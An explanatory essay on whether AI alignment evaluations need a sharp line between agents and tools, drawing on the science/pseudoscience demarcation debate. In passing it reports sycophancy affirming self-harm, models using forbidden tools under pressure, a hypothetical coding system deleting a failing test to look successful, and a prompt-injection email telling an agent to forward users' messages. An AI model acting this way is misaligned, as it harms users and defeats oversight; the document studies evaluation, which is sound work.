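# Whether alignment evaluations need a sharp line between agents and tools

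## What the line between agents and tools is supposed to do

An AI agent usually means a system that takes actions towards a goal over several steps with limited direction from a person. An AI tool returns an output on request and leaves the choice of action to whoever made the request. A chatbot that lists flights to Lisbon is a tool in this sense, while a system that compares the flights, books one and switches to another airline when the first is full is an agent. These cases are clear, but people disagree about where to draw the line between them. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a guidance page on the EU's main AI law, attributes the inconsistent use of the word "agent" partly to a "blurry and still evolving demarcation" between agents and other AI. In Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming*, Stuart Russell,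 a computer scientist at Berkeley, remarks that his field has for decades viewed all AI systems as agents, some of them very simple, a view that leaves no AI systems on the tool side of the line.

The vagueness of the word "agent" matters because some alignment evaluations, company safety policies and laws treat agents differently from other AI systems. Alignment evaluations check whether an AI system behaves as its developers and users intend, including when it could do otherwise. Whether they need a sharp line between agents and tools depends on what the line is for.

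Engineers also use "tools" for the programs that a model can call, such as a search engine or a calculator. A system can become an agent by having tools in this sense, which is roughly the opposite of being a tool.

### One model in four set-ups

A large language model on its own only turns text into more text. To do anything else, it needs a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a comparison of seven scaffolds, describes a cycle in which the scaffold sends the user's request to the model, carries out any actions specified in the output, and returns the results so that the model can continue. For example, if the output contains a command to open a file, the scaffold opens the file and adds its contents to the next input. After a few hundred rounds, the model may have rewritten a large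 program.

Now take a single language model and put it to work in four ways.

| Set-up | What the scaffold adds | Who decides whether an action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | A text box and no tools | A person, who reads the answer and does what they like with it |
| Search | A search engine | Nobody checks the searches; a person acts on the answer |
| Approval | Files, a code editor and a command line | A person, one step at a time |
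| Unattended | The same files, editor and command line | Nobody, until the day's run is over |

The weights, the numbers that training produced, are identical in every row. Most people would call the chat set-up a tool and the unattended set-up an agent, but the label for the two in between depends on the definition used. (The software developer Simon Willison collects these definitions in *19 posts tagged "agent-definitions"*.) Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the company that makes the Claude models, counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions, so the search set-up probably qualifies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a joint statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reserves the word for systems that plan, adapt and act "with little to no human oversight". By that definition,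 the search set-up might be an agent and the approval set-up might not, even though a system that edits code can do much more damage than one that looks things up.

A user can go from approving a system's actions to letting it work unattended by changing a setting. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, asks the user to approve every action by default. Anthropic found that new users switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the work more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for beginners, so they had not just stopped paying attention. A whole day without supervision was still far outside the product's ordinary range. In early January 2026, the median turn lasted around 45 seconds, and only about one in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes. Anthropic concludes that autonomy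 is a characteristic of a deployment, shaped by the model, the user and the product together, rather than a fixed property of a model.

### The model and the system built on it

The four set-ups are four systems built on one model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) makes the distinction between model and system precise, after a review of 896 academic records and more than 80 policy and standards documents. For present-day neural networks, a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, which specifies how those parameters turn inputs into outputs. A system consists of one or more models, an interface to an environment, and the configuration that connects them to any other components. A stored instruction that precedes every conversation is part of the system, as is a database that the software consults while it runs. A small set of trained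 parameters added to adapt the model is part of the model.

On this account, the system as a whole has the capacity to act. Sun and colleagues give the example of a game-playing AI, in which the model produces a probability for each possible move and the surrounding software, or scaffold, makes the move. Strictly speaking, the question "is this model an agent?" is incomplete, because it leaves out the scaffold.

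The weights still matter. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* says the company trains its models on ambiguous situations and rewards them for pausing instead of assuming. Any habit this training produces stays with the model in every scaffold. Two legal cases that Sun and colleagues discuss show how hard it is to assign a problem to either the model or the system around it. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. It faulted them, not the underlying model, because components of their system had elicited the output. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data behind its model, then allowed it back after OpenAI added disclosures to the service. The remedy changed the system, but the disputed data may have remained in the weights. EU law now attaches duties to both the model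 and the system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that an agent built on another company's general-purpose model creates two regulated objects, often with a different company responsible for each.

Evaluators face the same issue when they report a score. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, found that one scaffold gives the model no tools and another gives it 35. In some scaffolds the user drives the cycle, in others a fixed program does, and in others the model's output determines what happens next. A model that does well when a person picks out the relevant files may struggle when it has to find them. For this reason, *Scientist World* (2026), a test environment for AI researchers, compares models together with their scaffolds, and the Singapore Consensus asks evaluators to document the system version, the environment and how they elicited the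 behaviour. Testing the bare model and assuming that the result carries over takes fewer resources, but *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) calls that assumption "scaffold-generalization" and considers it strong and unsubstantiated.

### What the system can do and what it tends to do

Alignment evaluations test propensity more than capability. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. For example, a coding system may have the capability to delete a failing test so that its program appears to work. Whether it tends to do so when an honest repair would take longer is its propensity.

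Capabilities and propensities need to be measured separately because systems with similar capabilities can behave differently. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) compared such systems and found that differences in traits such as risk aversion, or willingness to make claims beyond their knowledge, led to predictable differences in performance. Propensities also vary with circumstances. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how often models used tools they should have left alone. Under standard conditions, the rate was 2.2% for o3 and 7.8% for o4-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025. Under pressure, rates among models that had looked safe rose as high as 59.3%.

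A model in a chat set-up can describe what it would do with a test file, but it can delete one only if a scaffold gives it the opportunity. This is probably the best reason to think that agents need their own alignment tests. However, it applies to any system that has opportunities to act, and systems differ in how much they can do.

### Three jobs for a line

Evaluators with limited time and money could use a line between agents and tools to decide which systems to test at all. If they tested only the systems that act, they would miss failures in systems that only talk. The Singapore Consensus recounts that in April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed excessive sycophancy in GPT-4o, a tendency to flatter and agree, and the model went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. The model did not need a command line to fail in this way, and a rule exempting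 chatbots would have exempted it from testing. A customer can also move a model from the chat set-up to the unattended one without retraining it, and an evaluator who had skipped the model as a chatbot would then have no results for it.

Once evaluators have decided to test a system, they still have to choose the tests. One candidate is a test for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the system reads, such as an email with an instruction to forward the user's messages to a stranger. The search set-up needs this test because it reads web pages, whether or not it is called an agent. Unlike the unattended set-up, the approval set-up also needs a test of whether the person approving actions still catches bad ones after dozens of requests; Anthropic reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to such requests. With only two labels, at least two of these set-ups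 would share a label and get the same tests. A short list of features (what the system can read, what it can change and who checks its actions) seems to be a better basis for choosing tests.

The remaining use of the line is to trigger requirements, such as extra security, a duty to report, or a legal obligation. Precision matters most here, because someone has to pay for compliance and someone else has to enforce it. Sun and colleagues argue that a non-specialist should be able to decide what a legal definition covers from the text alone, and that its elements should correspond to features an authority can observe or find in documents. The EU does not currently use "agent" as a trigger. The European Commission says that agents are not a separate category under the AI Act and that the existing definitions of systems and general-purpose models cover them. However, a model's level of autonomy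 or its tool use may still determine whether the EU designates it as posing systemic risk, which brings additional duties.

A line that works for one of these purposes can fail for another. Anthropic's working definition of an agent, a system with tools for taking actions, suited its study well because the company's records include tool calls, and researchers could sample 998,481 of them. The definition would be far too broad for a legal trigger. Only 0.8% of the sampled actions appeared irreversible, and the sample included agents that send meeting reminders. Something similar has already happened with the definition of an AI system. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, stated that its definition does not address liability. The EU then aligned the AI Act's definition with it, although the Act's purpose is to allocate responsibility, and Sun and colleagues see a potential mismatch as a result.

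### Three candidate answers

One answer is a sharp line, set by conditions that every agent meets and no tool meets in full. This would make obligations predictable and would also help research. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of tests and metrics, holds that the lack of an accepted definition makes work on agents harder to reproduce. The drawback is that, for systems close to the line, changing one approval setting could add or remove a whole body of duties.

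Another approach is to measure agency by degrees. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) proposes seven capacities, including planning, learning and autonomy, that a system can have to a greater or lesser extent. A robotic vacuum cleaner gets low scores rather than being ruled out as an agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. Measures like these describe the four set-ups far better than two labels can. But they do not set the level at which any requirement applies, and a company or regulator that chooses one has drawn a line again.

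Evaluators could also drop the general category and test for particular hazards, such as whether a system can break into a computer network or resists being switched off. Some of Anthropic's data support this approach, since risk and autonomy did not always go together. On ten-point scales, moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy, while sending those meeting reminders averaged 1.7 for risk and 7.6 for autonomy. Claude produced the scores, and Anthropic treats them as comparisons rather than exact measurements. But a list of hazards covers only those somebody thought of, and the Singapore Consensus warns that unexpected propensities often come to light after deployment. Evaluators who keep "agent" as a category are partly betting that unlisted hazards will turn up mostly among agents.

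The line could need to be sharp for some of these three purposes and not others. A regulator might reasonably want a sharp line to determine when rules apply, while an evaluator works from a list of hazards.

Philosophers of science have had a similar dispute. For decades they looked for a demarcation criterion, a test that would separate science from pseudoscience, but the tests they proposed kept either counting astrology as science or excluding respectable research. In 1983 Larry Laudan argued that they should give up the search. Others replied that several graded criteria could make the distinction that no single test had made. The dispute therefore illustrates all three answers and the objections to them.

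## Why no single test separated science from pseudoscience

In *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, Laudan (1983) argues, largely from history, for giving up the search for a test that separates science from pseudoscience. He traces the search back to Aristotle and finds that one proposed test after another failed on cases people already agreed about. A test can fail by excluding a science such as physics or by admitting a pseudoscience such as astrology. Verifiability and falsifiability, the two best-known tests of the twentieth century, failed in both ways.

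### Certainty and method

Aristotle held that scientific knowledge deals with causes, rests on logical demonstration and, above all, is certain. He thought that people grasp its first principles directly from the senses, cannot be wrong about them, and can prove everything else from them. He also distinguished knowing how from knowing why. A shipbuilder knows that sealed wood floats, but only a scientist can demonstrate why.

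Astronomy failed on both counts. By Ptolemy's time, in the second century, astronomers had largely stopped trying to derive the planets' motions from the nature of the planets. Instead, they built mathematical models to predict each planet's position and checked the predictions against observations. They knew this procedure could go wrong. Until the early seventeenth century, most scholars therefore denied that mathematical astronomy was a science.

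Galileo and Newton no longer required a science to explain causes, but they still required it to be certain. Newton admitted he did not know what caused gravity, but he considered his account scientific because he took its conclusions to be certain. By the mid-nineteenth century, most thinkers accepted that any scientific theory may need correction, so requiring certainty would have ruled out every science. Newton's theory did turn out to need correction. Physicists now use it as an approximation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008) remarks that claiming more for it today would be pseudoscientific.

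Nineteenth-century writers such as Auguste Comte and Ernst Mach looked to the scientific method instead. They conceded that scientists using it would make mistakes, but thought they would soon find and correct them. To use the method as a test, these writers had to show that all the sciences shared it and that it was better than its rivals, but they could not agree on what it was. Some meant rules for generalising from observations. Others wanted theories to refer only to observable things, a rule that would now exclude electrons and genes. William Whewell and Charles Peirce thought the test was whether a theory correctly predicted something surprising. Rules such as "postulate simple theories" were too vague for anyone to tell who was breaking them. In 1908 the physicist Pierre Duhem also pointed out that the methods philosophers described differed greatly from the ones scientists used.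 Meanwhile, scientists kept denouncing phrenologists and spiritualists without agreeing on what was wrong with them.

### Verifiability

Around 1930 the logical positivists of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists, based their test on the meaning of statements. In the strict version that Laudan discusses, a statement is meaningful and scientific if observations could verify it completely. No universal law passes this test. "All planets move in ellipses" fails because nobody can check every planet at every time. "The Earth is flat" passes because we can easily describe observations that would verify it.

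The flat-Earth example is slightly unfair to the positivists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they wanted to separate science from metaphysics, meaning claims that no observation could bear on. They had no particular reason to exclude a factual claim just because it was false. Later writers presented verifiability as a test for pseudoscience, which was never its purpose. The problem with universal laws is more serious, because a test that excludes the law of gravity can't separate science from either metaphysics or pseudoscience.

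### Falsifiability

Karl Popper reversed the test by asking whether observations could refute a theory rather than prove it. One planet travelling in a square would refute the claim that all planets move in ellipses, which no number of elliptical orbits can prove. In *Popper's Account of Scientific Theories*, a selection from his book *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) says the idea came to him in Vienna in the winter of 1919–20. He had been comparing Einstein's theory of relativity with Marx's theory of history, Freud's psychoanalysis and Alfred Adler's "individual psychology". Admirers of Marx, Freud and Adler were impressed that the three men's theories seemed to explain everything in their fields.

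Popper was then helping Adler with social work among children in the city's working-class districts. He once described a case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings, and Adler easily explained it, although he had never seen the child. Popper asked how he could be so sure. Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that with this new case it had presumably become thousand-and-one-fold. Popper suspected that Adler had also interpreted every earlier case through the theory and then counted it as support.

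Popper argues that if a theory fits whatever anyone does, one more fitting case is no evidence for it. He imagines a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. Freud could explain the first man by repression and the second by sublimation. Adler could say that both men felt inferior, and that one needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue.

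Einstein's theory took a risk. It implied that the sun's gravity bends starlight, so that stars near the sun should appear to have moved slightly away from it. The sun's glare normally hides these stars, but during an eclipse astronomers can photograph them and compare the result with a photograph of the same stars at night. Arthur Eddington's expedition did this in 1919 and found the shift. If the shift had definitely been absent, Popper says, the theory would simply have been wrong. (In a footnote he admits that an older theory of light could account for about half of the effect, so the size of the shift mattered as well.)

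Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if some conceivable observation would conflict with it, and that confirmations count only when they come from risky predictions. He was not claiming that Einstein was right and Freud was wrong, and he recalls that few of the students in his circle would have said they believed Einstein's theory was true.

Popper's falsifiability test can count a theory as scientific even if it is false. Laudan lists flat-Earthers, Big Foot searchers, water diviners and astrologers, who all pass as long as they name some observation, however improbable, that would change their minds. Popper himself used astrology as an example of a pseudoscience, yet researchers have tested it and found it false. The test also has trouble with claims that something exists, because however long people fail to find a missing link, they might have been looking in the wrong place.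 The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem* adds the example of string theory, which is part of physics although nobody can refute it, at least for now.

Popper himself misjudged at least one important case. He once called Darwinism a "metaphysical research program" rather than a testable theory. In 1977 he conceded that natural selection was testable, though difficult to test.

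He also answered the objection about astrology by saying that a doctrine stops being scientific when its supporters refuse to accept that it has failed. He thought this had happened to Marxism, which made real predictions that turned out false. The reply probably does exclude most astrologers, but it changes the test. Whoever applies it now has to look at how a theory's supporters behave and know when they should have given up.

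### Why one failed prediction does not settle the matter

Duhem had already seen why it is hard to know when to give up a theory. Nobody tests a theory by itself. In 1919 the astronomers were relying on Einstein's theory and also on their telescopes and cameras. If the stars had not shifted, they would have been right to check the equipment before giving up on Einstein. Write T for the theory, A for all the auxiliary assumptions and O for the predicted observation. The test then has this form:

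If T and A are both true, O will occur.
O does not occur.
Therefore T and A are not both true.

Logic alone cannot show whether the fault lies in T, in A or in both, so a supporter who wants to keep T can always revise A.

Sometimes it is right to revise a background assumption instead of the theory being tested. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Instead of rejecting the theory, Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in September 1846 astronomers found Neptune where his calculations had led them to look. Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, so Le Verrier proposed another planet, which he named Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. This time the error was in Newton's theory, and Einstein's theory eventually explained Mercury's orbit without an extra planet.

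Popper knew that supporters could rescue a theory by adding assumptions, and he thought that doing so lowered its scientific status. But Le Verrier twice rescued Newton's theory by proposing an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune but never found Vulcan. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says, falsifiability gives no way to tell an acceptable rescue from an unacceptable one. Le Verrier's proposals do seem different from Adler's, as a defender of Popper could point out, because astronomers could check them by looking for the planets. But that doesn't settle how long astronomers should have kept looking for Vulcan before they doubted Newton.

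### Laudan's three questions

Before he turns to the twentieth-century tests, Laudan asks three questions about what any such test is supposed to do.

He begins with three requirements for a criterion. It must fit the clear cases, so a definition that made the major theories of physics unscientific would be wrong. It must also identify a difference in how well grounded the beliefs are. Scientists may earn more than other people or know more mathematics, but neither fact is a reason to believe them. Finally, it must be precise enough for people to tell whether a given activity meets it.

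Laudan next asks whether the criterion gives necessary conditions, sufficient conditions or both. Every science meets a necessary condition, but physics could meet one without being a science, because some non-sciences might meet it too. A sufficient condition is one that only sciences meet, though not all of them have to, so astrology could fail it and still be a science. Laudan concludes that telling science from non-science requires a set of conditions that is both necessary and sufficient.

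This is correct only for someone who has to sort everything into two groups. Lutz, discussing intelligent design, a later form of creationism, notes that a theory is not scientific if it fails a necessary condition for being science, and Laudan accepts this. A school board that only wants to keep one doctrine out of its science lessons could therefore rely on a single necessary condition, provided it had a good one.

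Finally, Laudan asks what follows from calling a belief scientific or unscientific. Philosophers, he says, have usually designed their criteria to discredit a particular target. Aristotle wanted to embarrass the followers of Hippocratic medicine, the positivists wanted to get rid of metaphysics, and Popper wanted to discredit Marx and Freud. Laudan accepts that criteria can pass judgement on beliefs. But "unscientific" is a damaging word, and people act on it in ways that have moral, social and economic effects, so he wants the arguments for any criterion to be especially strong.

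### Degrees of testability and the variety of the sciences

Laudan objects to saving Popper's test by making scientific status a matter of degree, which would place physics above astrology. Popper had allowed that some theories are more testable than others, but Laudan says the only worked-out theory of degrees, Popper's own, can compare two theories only when one entails the other. For example, "All planets move in ellipses" entails "Mars moves in an ellipse". Any observation that refutes the claim about Mars also refutes the claim about all planets, while a non-elliptical orbit for Venus would refute only the broader claim, so the broader claim is more testable. Neither relativity nor astrology entails the other, so Popper's theory cannot rank them.

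Laudan adds that even if we could rank theories by testability, a highly testable theory might deserve no belief, because it might have failed every test. His complaint about entailment applies to Popper's measure, and someone could devise a better one. His point about belief applies to any measure of testability, but not to a measure of how well a theory has stood up to its tests. Most philosophers now working on demarcation treat scientific status as a matter of degree.

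Laudan then finds problems with other proposed tests. If being well tested makes a claim scientific, then a carpenter's knowledge that a mitre joint is stronger than a flush joint counts as science, and a physicist's new conjecture does not. If making progress makes a field scientific, then literary criticism and military strategy have a claim to be sciences, and Laudan suggests that acoustics may not have been one between 1750 and 1780. A test that requires later theories to keep earlier ones as special cases also fails, because scientific theories do not always do this.

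Laudan thinks these failures have a common cause, which is that the sciences share no feature that makes their claims better grounded. Some sciences are growing fast and others are not, some theories have made many surprising predictions and others hardly any, and much the same is true outside science. If there is no shared feature for a criterion to identify, the problem of demarcation is spurious. Laudan admits that he cannot prove this. His evidence is the long run of failures and the evident variety of the sciences, but people can accept that variety without accepting his conclusion. Fillion (2020), in *Discussion of "The Demise of the Demarcation Problem"*, a teaching handout, points out that the Vienna Circle philosopher Otto Neurath also denied that there was a single scientific method, yet Neurath led a movement for the unity of science.

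Laudan advises asking whether a belief is well founded rather than whether it is scientific. This means asking what evidence supports the claim and whether anyone has tested it properly. These questions apply equally to physics, carpentry and astrology, and can be answered without drawing a border between the three. He would drop the words "pseudo-science" and "unscientific", which he calls "hollow phrases which do only emotive work for us".

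### A test of science in court

Laudan had a recent court case in mind. In March 1981 the governor of Arkansas signed Act 590, which required schools that taught evolution to give "balanced treatment" to "creation science", a set of claims that included a sudden creation from nothing, a worldwide flood and a young Earth. The American Civil Liberties Union challenged the law and called scientists, theologians, teachers and a philosopher, Michael Ruse, as witnesses. Ruse (2021) explains in *The Arkansas Creationism Trial Forty Years On* that the creationists had themselves brought philosophy into the dispute. They had read Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* and argued that evolution and creation were rival frameworks, or paradigms, and that reason alone could not decide between them.

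Ruse told the court that scientists must be able to think of something that would show their theory to be wrong. For evolution, he suggested finding mammals in very old rocks, then no trace of them for a vast stretch of time, and then mammals again. Judge William Overton adopted his account almost word for word. In the U.S. District Court's *McLean v. Arkansas Bd. of Ed* (1982), he listed five "essential characteristics of science":

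1. Natural law guides it.
2. Its explanations appeal to natural law.
3. People can test it against what they observe.
4. Scientists treat its conclusions as tentative.
5. It is falsifiable.

Overton found that creation science did not meet these criteria. Creation from nothing depended on a supernatural act, which no natural law could explain and no observation could test. The Act also said that living things change only within fixed "kinds", but no witness could name a scientific authority that recognised the term. One witness thought there might be between 100 and 10,000 kinds. Overton also found that creation science was not tentative, since the Creation Research Society required its members to believe that Genesis was historically and scientifically true.

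Laudan agreed that creation science was bad, but he thought these were the wrong reasons. *Creationism on Trial*, a philosopher's reassessment almost twenty years later, sets out his objections. Creationists make many claims that have been tested and found false, and calling those claims untestable gives up the best argument against them. Creationists had also revised their views in response to criticism, and in any case stubbornness is a fault in people, not in theories. Scientists also can't always explain a phenomenon by a law when they first establish that it exists. Laudan thought the victory had promoted "a false stereotype" of science. The ruling itself partly supports him. It reports a witness for the state as saying that "no rational scientist" would believe the Earth was less than a million years old, which suggests that the claim can be tested.

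Ruse (1982), in *Creation-Science is Not Science*, treats falsifiability as one part of a spectrum of features, not as a complete test. In his view creation science had none of these features. He says that no neat set of necessary and sufficient conditions picks out everything people have called science, and he allows for borderline cases, perhaps including psychoanalysis. Dolby was less sure about creation science. He reviewed the usual criteria and found that they "do not force a clear decision", especially as creation science resembles some orthodox science of the eighteenth century.

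Ruse's direct reply to Laudan was that the US Constitution stops a state from promoting religion but not from teaching bad science. The plaintiffs therefore had to show that creationism was not science at all, rather than just weak science.

This is a good reason to want a yes-or-no answer, but *Creationism on Trial* argues that the case did not need one. Under the precedent that Overton applied, a law is unconstitutional if it lacks a secular purpose, if its main effect is to advance or inhibit religion, or if it entangles government with religion too closely. Act 590 failed all three tests, and failing any one was enough. The definition of science mattered only to the second test. Overton reasoned that the Act would advance religion and could not advance science, so its only real effect was to advance religion. He could equally have said that the Act would not advance *good* science. He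 may have meant this, since he dismissed the claim that humans and apes have separate ancestors as "a bald assertion", although scientists can test it. On this reading, the five criteria mattered less to the outcome than Ruse or Laudan supposed.

In 2005 another federal court ruled in *Kitzmiller v. Dover* that intelligent design was not science. Pennock (2009), in *Can't philosophers tell the difference between science and religion?*, reports that creationists cited Laudan to argue that no court could legitimately draw that line. Laudan had warned that philosophers use criteria as weapons, and the creationists were using the lack of a criterion in the same way.

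### The questions put to a definition of an agent

Laudan's questions need only small changes before they apply to AI agents and tools.

1. What does the definition have to get right? It should fit the clear cases, such as the chatbot that lists flights and the system that books them and rebooks when one is full. If every AI system counts as an agent, as Russell says his field has long assumed, the definition cannot separate agents from tools. It should also identify a difference that matters for alignment, and evaluators should be able to tell whether a particular system meets it.

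2. Does it give conditions that every agent meets, conditions that only agents meet, or both? Evaluators can use a condition that every agent meets to exempt the systems that lack it, but not to show that any system is an agent. With a condition that only agents meet, they can identify some agents but cannot exempt anything else. A rule that has to place every system on one side or the other needs both.

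3. What happens to a system once somebody calls it an agent? It might get a different set of tests, or its developer might have to add security or report to a regulator. The more the label costs, the stronger the case for the definition should be, and the more reason a developer has to prefer one that leaves its own product out.

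## Many graded criteria in place of one test

After test after test had failed, Laudan concluded that the sciences share no feature for a test to find. He may have been right about that and still wrong to give up the distinction, because people successfully use many words whose cases share no single feature. Ludwig Wittgenstein's example was the word "game". Football and poker both need opponents and solitaire doesn't, but solitaire and poker both use cards. Bárdos and Tuboly (2025), in *Science, Pseudoscience, and the Demarcation Problem*, quote Wittgenstein's advice to "look and see" whether games have something in common rather than insist that they must. Wittgenstein compared games to a family, whose members may share a build, an eye colour or a way of walking without all having any one trait. Philosophers call a concept of this kind a family resemblance or cluster concept.

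Wittgenstein also thought that people learn such words from examples. Someone describes a few games and adds that these and similar things are called games. The learner isn't missing a hidden boundary, because nobody has drawn one. "We can draw a boundary for a special purpose", he wrote, but the word was usable before anybody did. A town council that bans ball games from a park has to decide whether frisbee counts. Its decision settles what people may do in the park but doesn't affect how anyone uses the word elsewhere.

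### Pigliucci's two axes

The philosopher John Dupré suggested in 1993 that science is a concept of this kind. Pigliucci (2013) takes up the suggestion in *The Demarcation Problem*, a reply to Laudan. He had already made a similar argument about biological species. One well-known definition of a species depends on reproductive isolation, but biologists have never agreed on a definition that works for every organism, and they still manage to use the word. Pigliucci thinks that bacterial and mammalian species share only a few features, and that vertebrate and invertebrate species share more.

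Pigliucci accepts Laudan's requirement that a criterion should fit most of the cases people already agree on. He rejects Laudan's demand for necessary and sufficient conditions, which he finds old-fashioned. He instead proposes two scales, one for how much empirical support a field has and one for how sound its theory is, including whether the theory is coherent.

| Field | Empirical support | Theoretical soundness |
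|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | High | High |
| Psychology, economics | High | Incomplete, with no framework that everyone accepts |
| String theory | None so far that is new | High, with very sophisticated mathematics |
| Search for extraterrestrial intelligence | None so far | Sketchy, with little progress since the 1960s |
| Astrology | Very low | Very low |

Pigliucci's scale handles astrology better than falsifiability does. Popper's test had trouble excluding astrology because researchers can test astrologers' claims. On Pigliucci's scale, the results count against astrology because it has failed every properly controlled test. Its theory also does badly because it is incoherent and conflicts with physics and astronomy, so anyone who accepted it would have to reject most of the established sciences.

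The search for extraterrestrial intelligence is harder to place. Pigliucci puts it among the fields that might become sciences, well away from astrology, but his own description of it (no evidence and a sketchy theory) would put the two quite close together. They seem to differ because astrologers have carried on after getting a negative answer, while the people listening for radio signals have not had an answer yet. Neither of his two scales measures this difference. Pigliucci says that two scales are only a start and that each probably breaks down into several factors, so he could add a third, though this would move him towards a long list of criteria.

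He also suggests that fuzzy logic could make the account rigorous. In ordinary logic a person is either old or not old, so there must be a birthday on which they became old. Fuzzy logic avoids this by allowing a statement to be true to some degree between 0 and 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that string theory scores 0.9 for theoretical soundness and 0.1 for empirical support, and that astrology scores 0.1 for both. A common fuzzy rule for "and" takes the lower of the two scores:

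String theory: min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.1
Astrology: min(0.1, 0.1) = 0.1

By this rule, string theory is no more scientific than astrology. If we average the scores instead, string theory gets 0.5 and astrology still gets 0.1. We can do either calculation with fuzzy logic, but we have to decide whether strong theory can make up for missing evidence. Pigliucci concedes that the measurements would be controversial, but the rule for combining them would be too.

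### Mahner's list and Fernandez-Beanato's cut-off

Martin Mahner uses more features and applies them to whole fields instead of single theories. A field, in his sense, is a group of people and their practices, aimed at gaining some sort of knowledge, so parapsychology is a field even if nobody can read minds. Mahner adopts a list of ten components from the philosopher Mario Bunge. Two are a trained research community and a society that leaves it free to work. Three are what the community starts from, namely a philosophical outlook, up-to-date logic and mathematics, and well-confirmed results from neighbouring fields. The other five are the things it studies, its problems, its growing stock of tested knowledge, its aims and its methods.

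Bunge expected a science to satisfy all ten, at least approximately. A looser rule might require at least seven, which Bárdos and Tuboly calculate could be done in 176 ways: 120 with exactly seven of the ten, 45 with eight, 10 with nine and 1 with all ten. Many of these combinations may not exist, because some features tend to occur together. Even so, two sciences could share as few as four of the ten features. The rule would still give a definite answer for every field, so a cluster concept can have a sharp boundary if someone decides to set one.

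Damian Fernandez-Beanato has proposed a way to choose where to draw the line between science and non-science. He starts from fields that everyone accepts as sciences and sets the cut-offs by the lowest scores among them. Palaeontology would lower some cut-offs, because palaeontologists can't experiment on dinosaurs as zoologists do on living animals. *A working scientific demarcation* (Fernandez-Beanato, 2022) presents his version of Mahner's programme as a "directly applicable practical decision procedure" that courts, regulators, and health and education providers could use.

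Parapsychology is a good test of the procedure. In the 1930s and 1940s, Joseph Banks Rhine and his colleagues investigated telepathy with strict experimental protocols, complex statistics and the usual scientific quality controls. They might well outscore palaeontologists on method. If their total score were also higher, no cut-off could admit palaeontology and exclude parapsychology. Whoever ran the scale would have to add a feature or change a weight until palaeontology scored higher. Adjusting a measure to fit clear cases is reasonable, but after enough adjustments the measure only reproduces the judgements used to build it and would be a poor guide to a new field.

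The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is hard to imagine how anyone would put a number on how scientific a field is. It also objects that Fernandez-Beanato treats science as a single practice and looks for a timeless definition, although what counts as science changes as knowledge grows.

### Who chooses the features

Lists of criteria tend to grow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mahner later named 20 criteria and thought there might be as many as 50. Angelo Fasce collected 70 from 21 published lists. That is too many to work with, and it isn't obvious which to drop.

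Weighting the criteria would help, since ignoring contrary evidence is a worse fault in a field than publishing too little. Fred Gruenberger's 1964 article "A Measure for Crackpots" awarded different numbers of points for public verifiability, controlled experiments, open-mindedness and other criteria. More recently, Ilmari Hirvonen and Janne Karisto suggested adding up the weights of the criteria a field meets and comparing the total with a limit. But there seems to be no principled way to choose the weights, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, and a small change in them could move a borderline field across the limit.

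Samuel Schindler has a more basic objection to family resemblance, which is that anything resembles anything else in some respect. Astrologers and astronomers both calculate the positions of planets, and stamp collectors classify their specimens as carefully as botanists do. To know which resemblances matter, we already need some idea of what science is, and the cluster was supposed to supply that idea.

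Maarten Boudry's approach partly answers this. He starts from the idea that pseudoscience makes unreliable claims look reliable. A theory can be unreliable in countless ways, he argues, but there are fewer ways to create a false impression of reliability, and they vary little between fields. They include borrowed technical vocabulary, claims of persecution, and arguments that turn every objection into further support. Each item is on Boudry's list because it helps create that impression, whereas most lists of criteria have no such rationale. The Stanford Encyclopedia contrasts a palaeontologist who has misidentified a thigh bone with a creationist who believes that people lived alongside *Tyrannosaurus rex*. Both are wrong, but the palaeontologist will listen to colleagues and probably give way if their arguments are good, while the creationist will avoid the arguments that matter most.

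Which features belong on a list of what makes an AI system an agent depends on what the list is for. A list meant to predict which systems can do damage unsupervised should include access to a command line but not a friendly manner. If nobody has said what the list is for, there is no basis for including one and not the other, since both are features that some agents have.

### Agreement on cases

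Philosophers who disagree about how to distinguish science from pseudoscience still agree that astrology is a pseudoscience. Thomas Kuhn noticed that his own criterion, whether people in a field have puzzles they can solve, was completely different from Popper's but led to nearly the same verdicts. Hardly any scholar in the sciences or humanities disputes that creationism, homeopathy, dowsing and Holocaust denial are pseudosciences. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this agreement despite differing criteria as puzzling, and as a sign that philosophers still have work to do.

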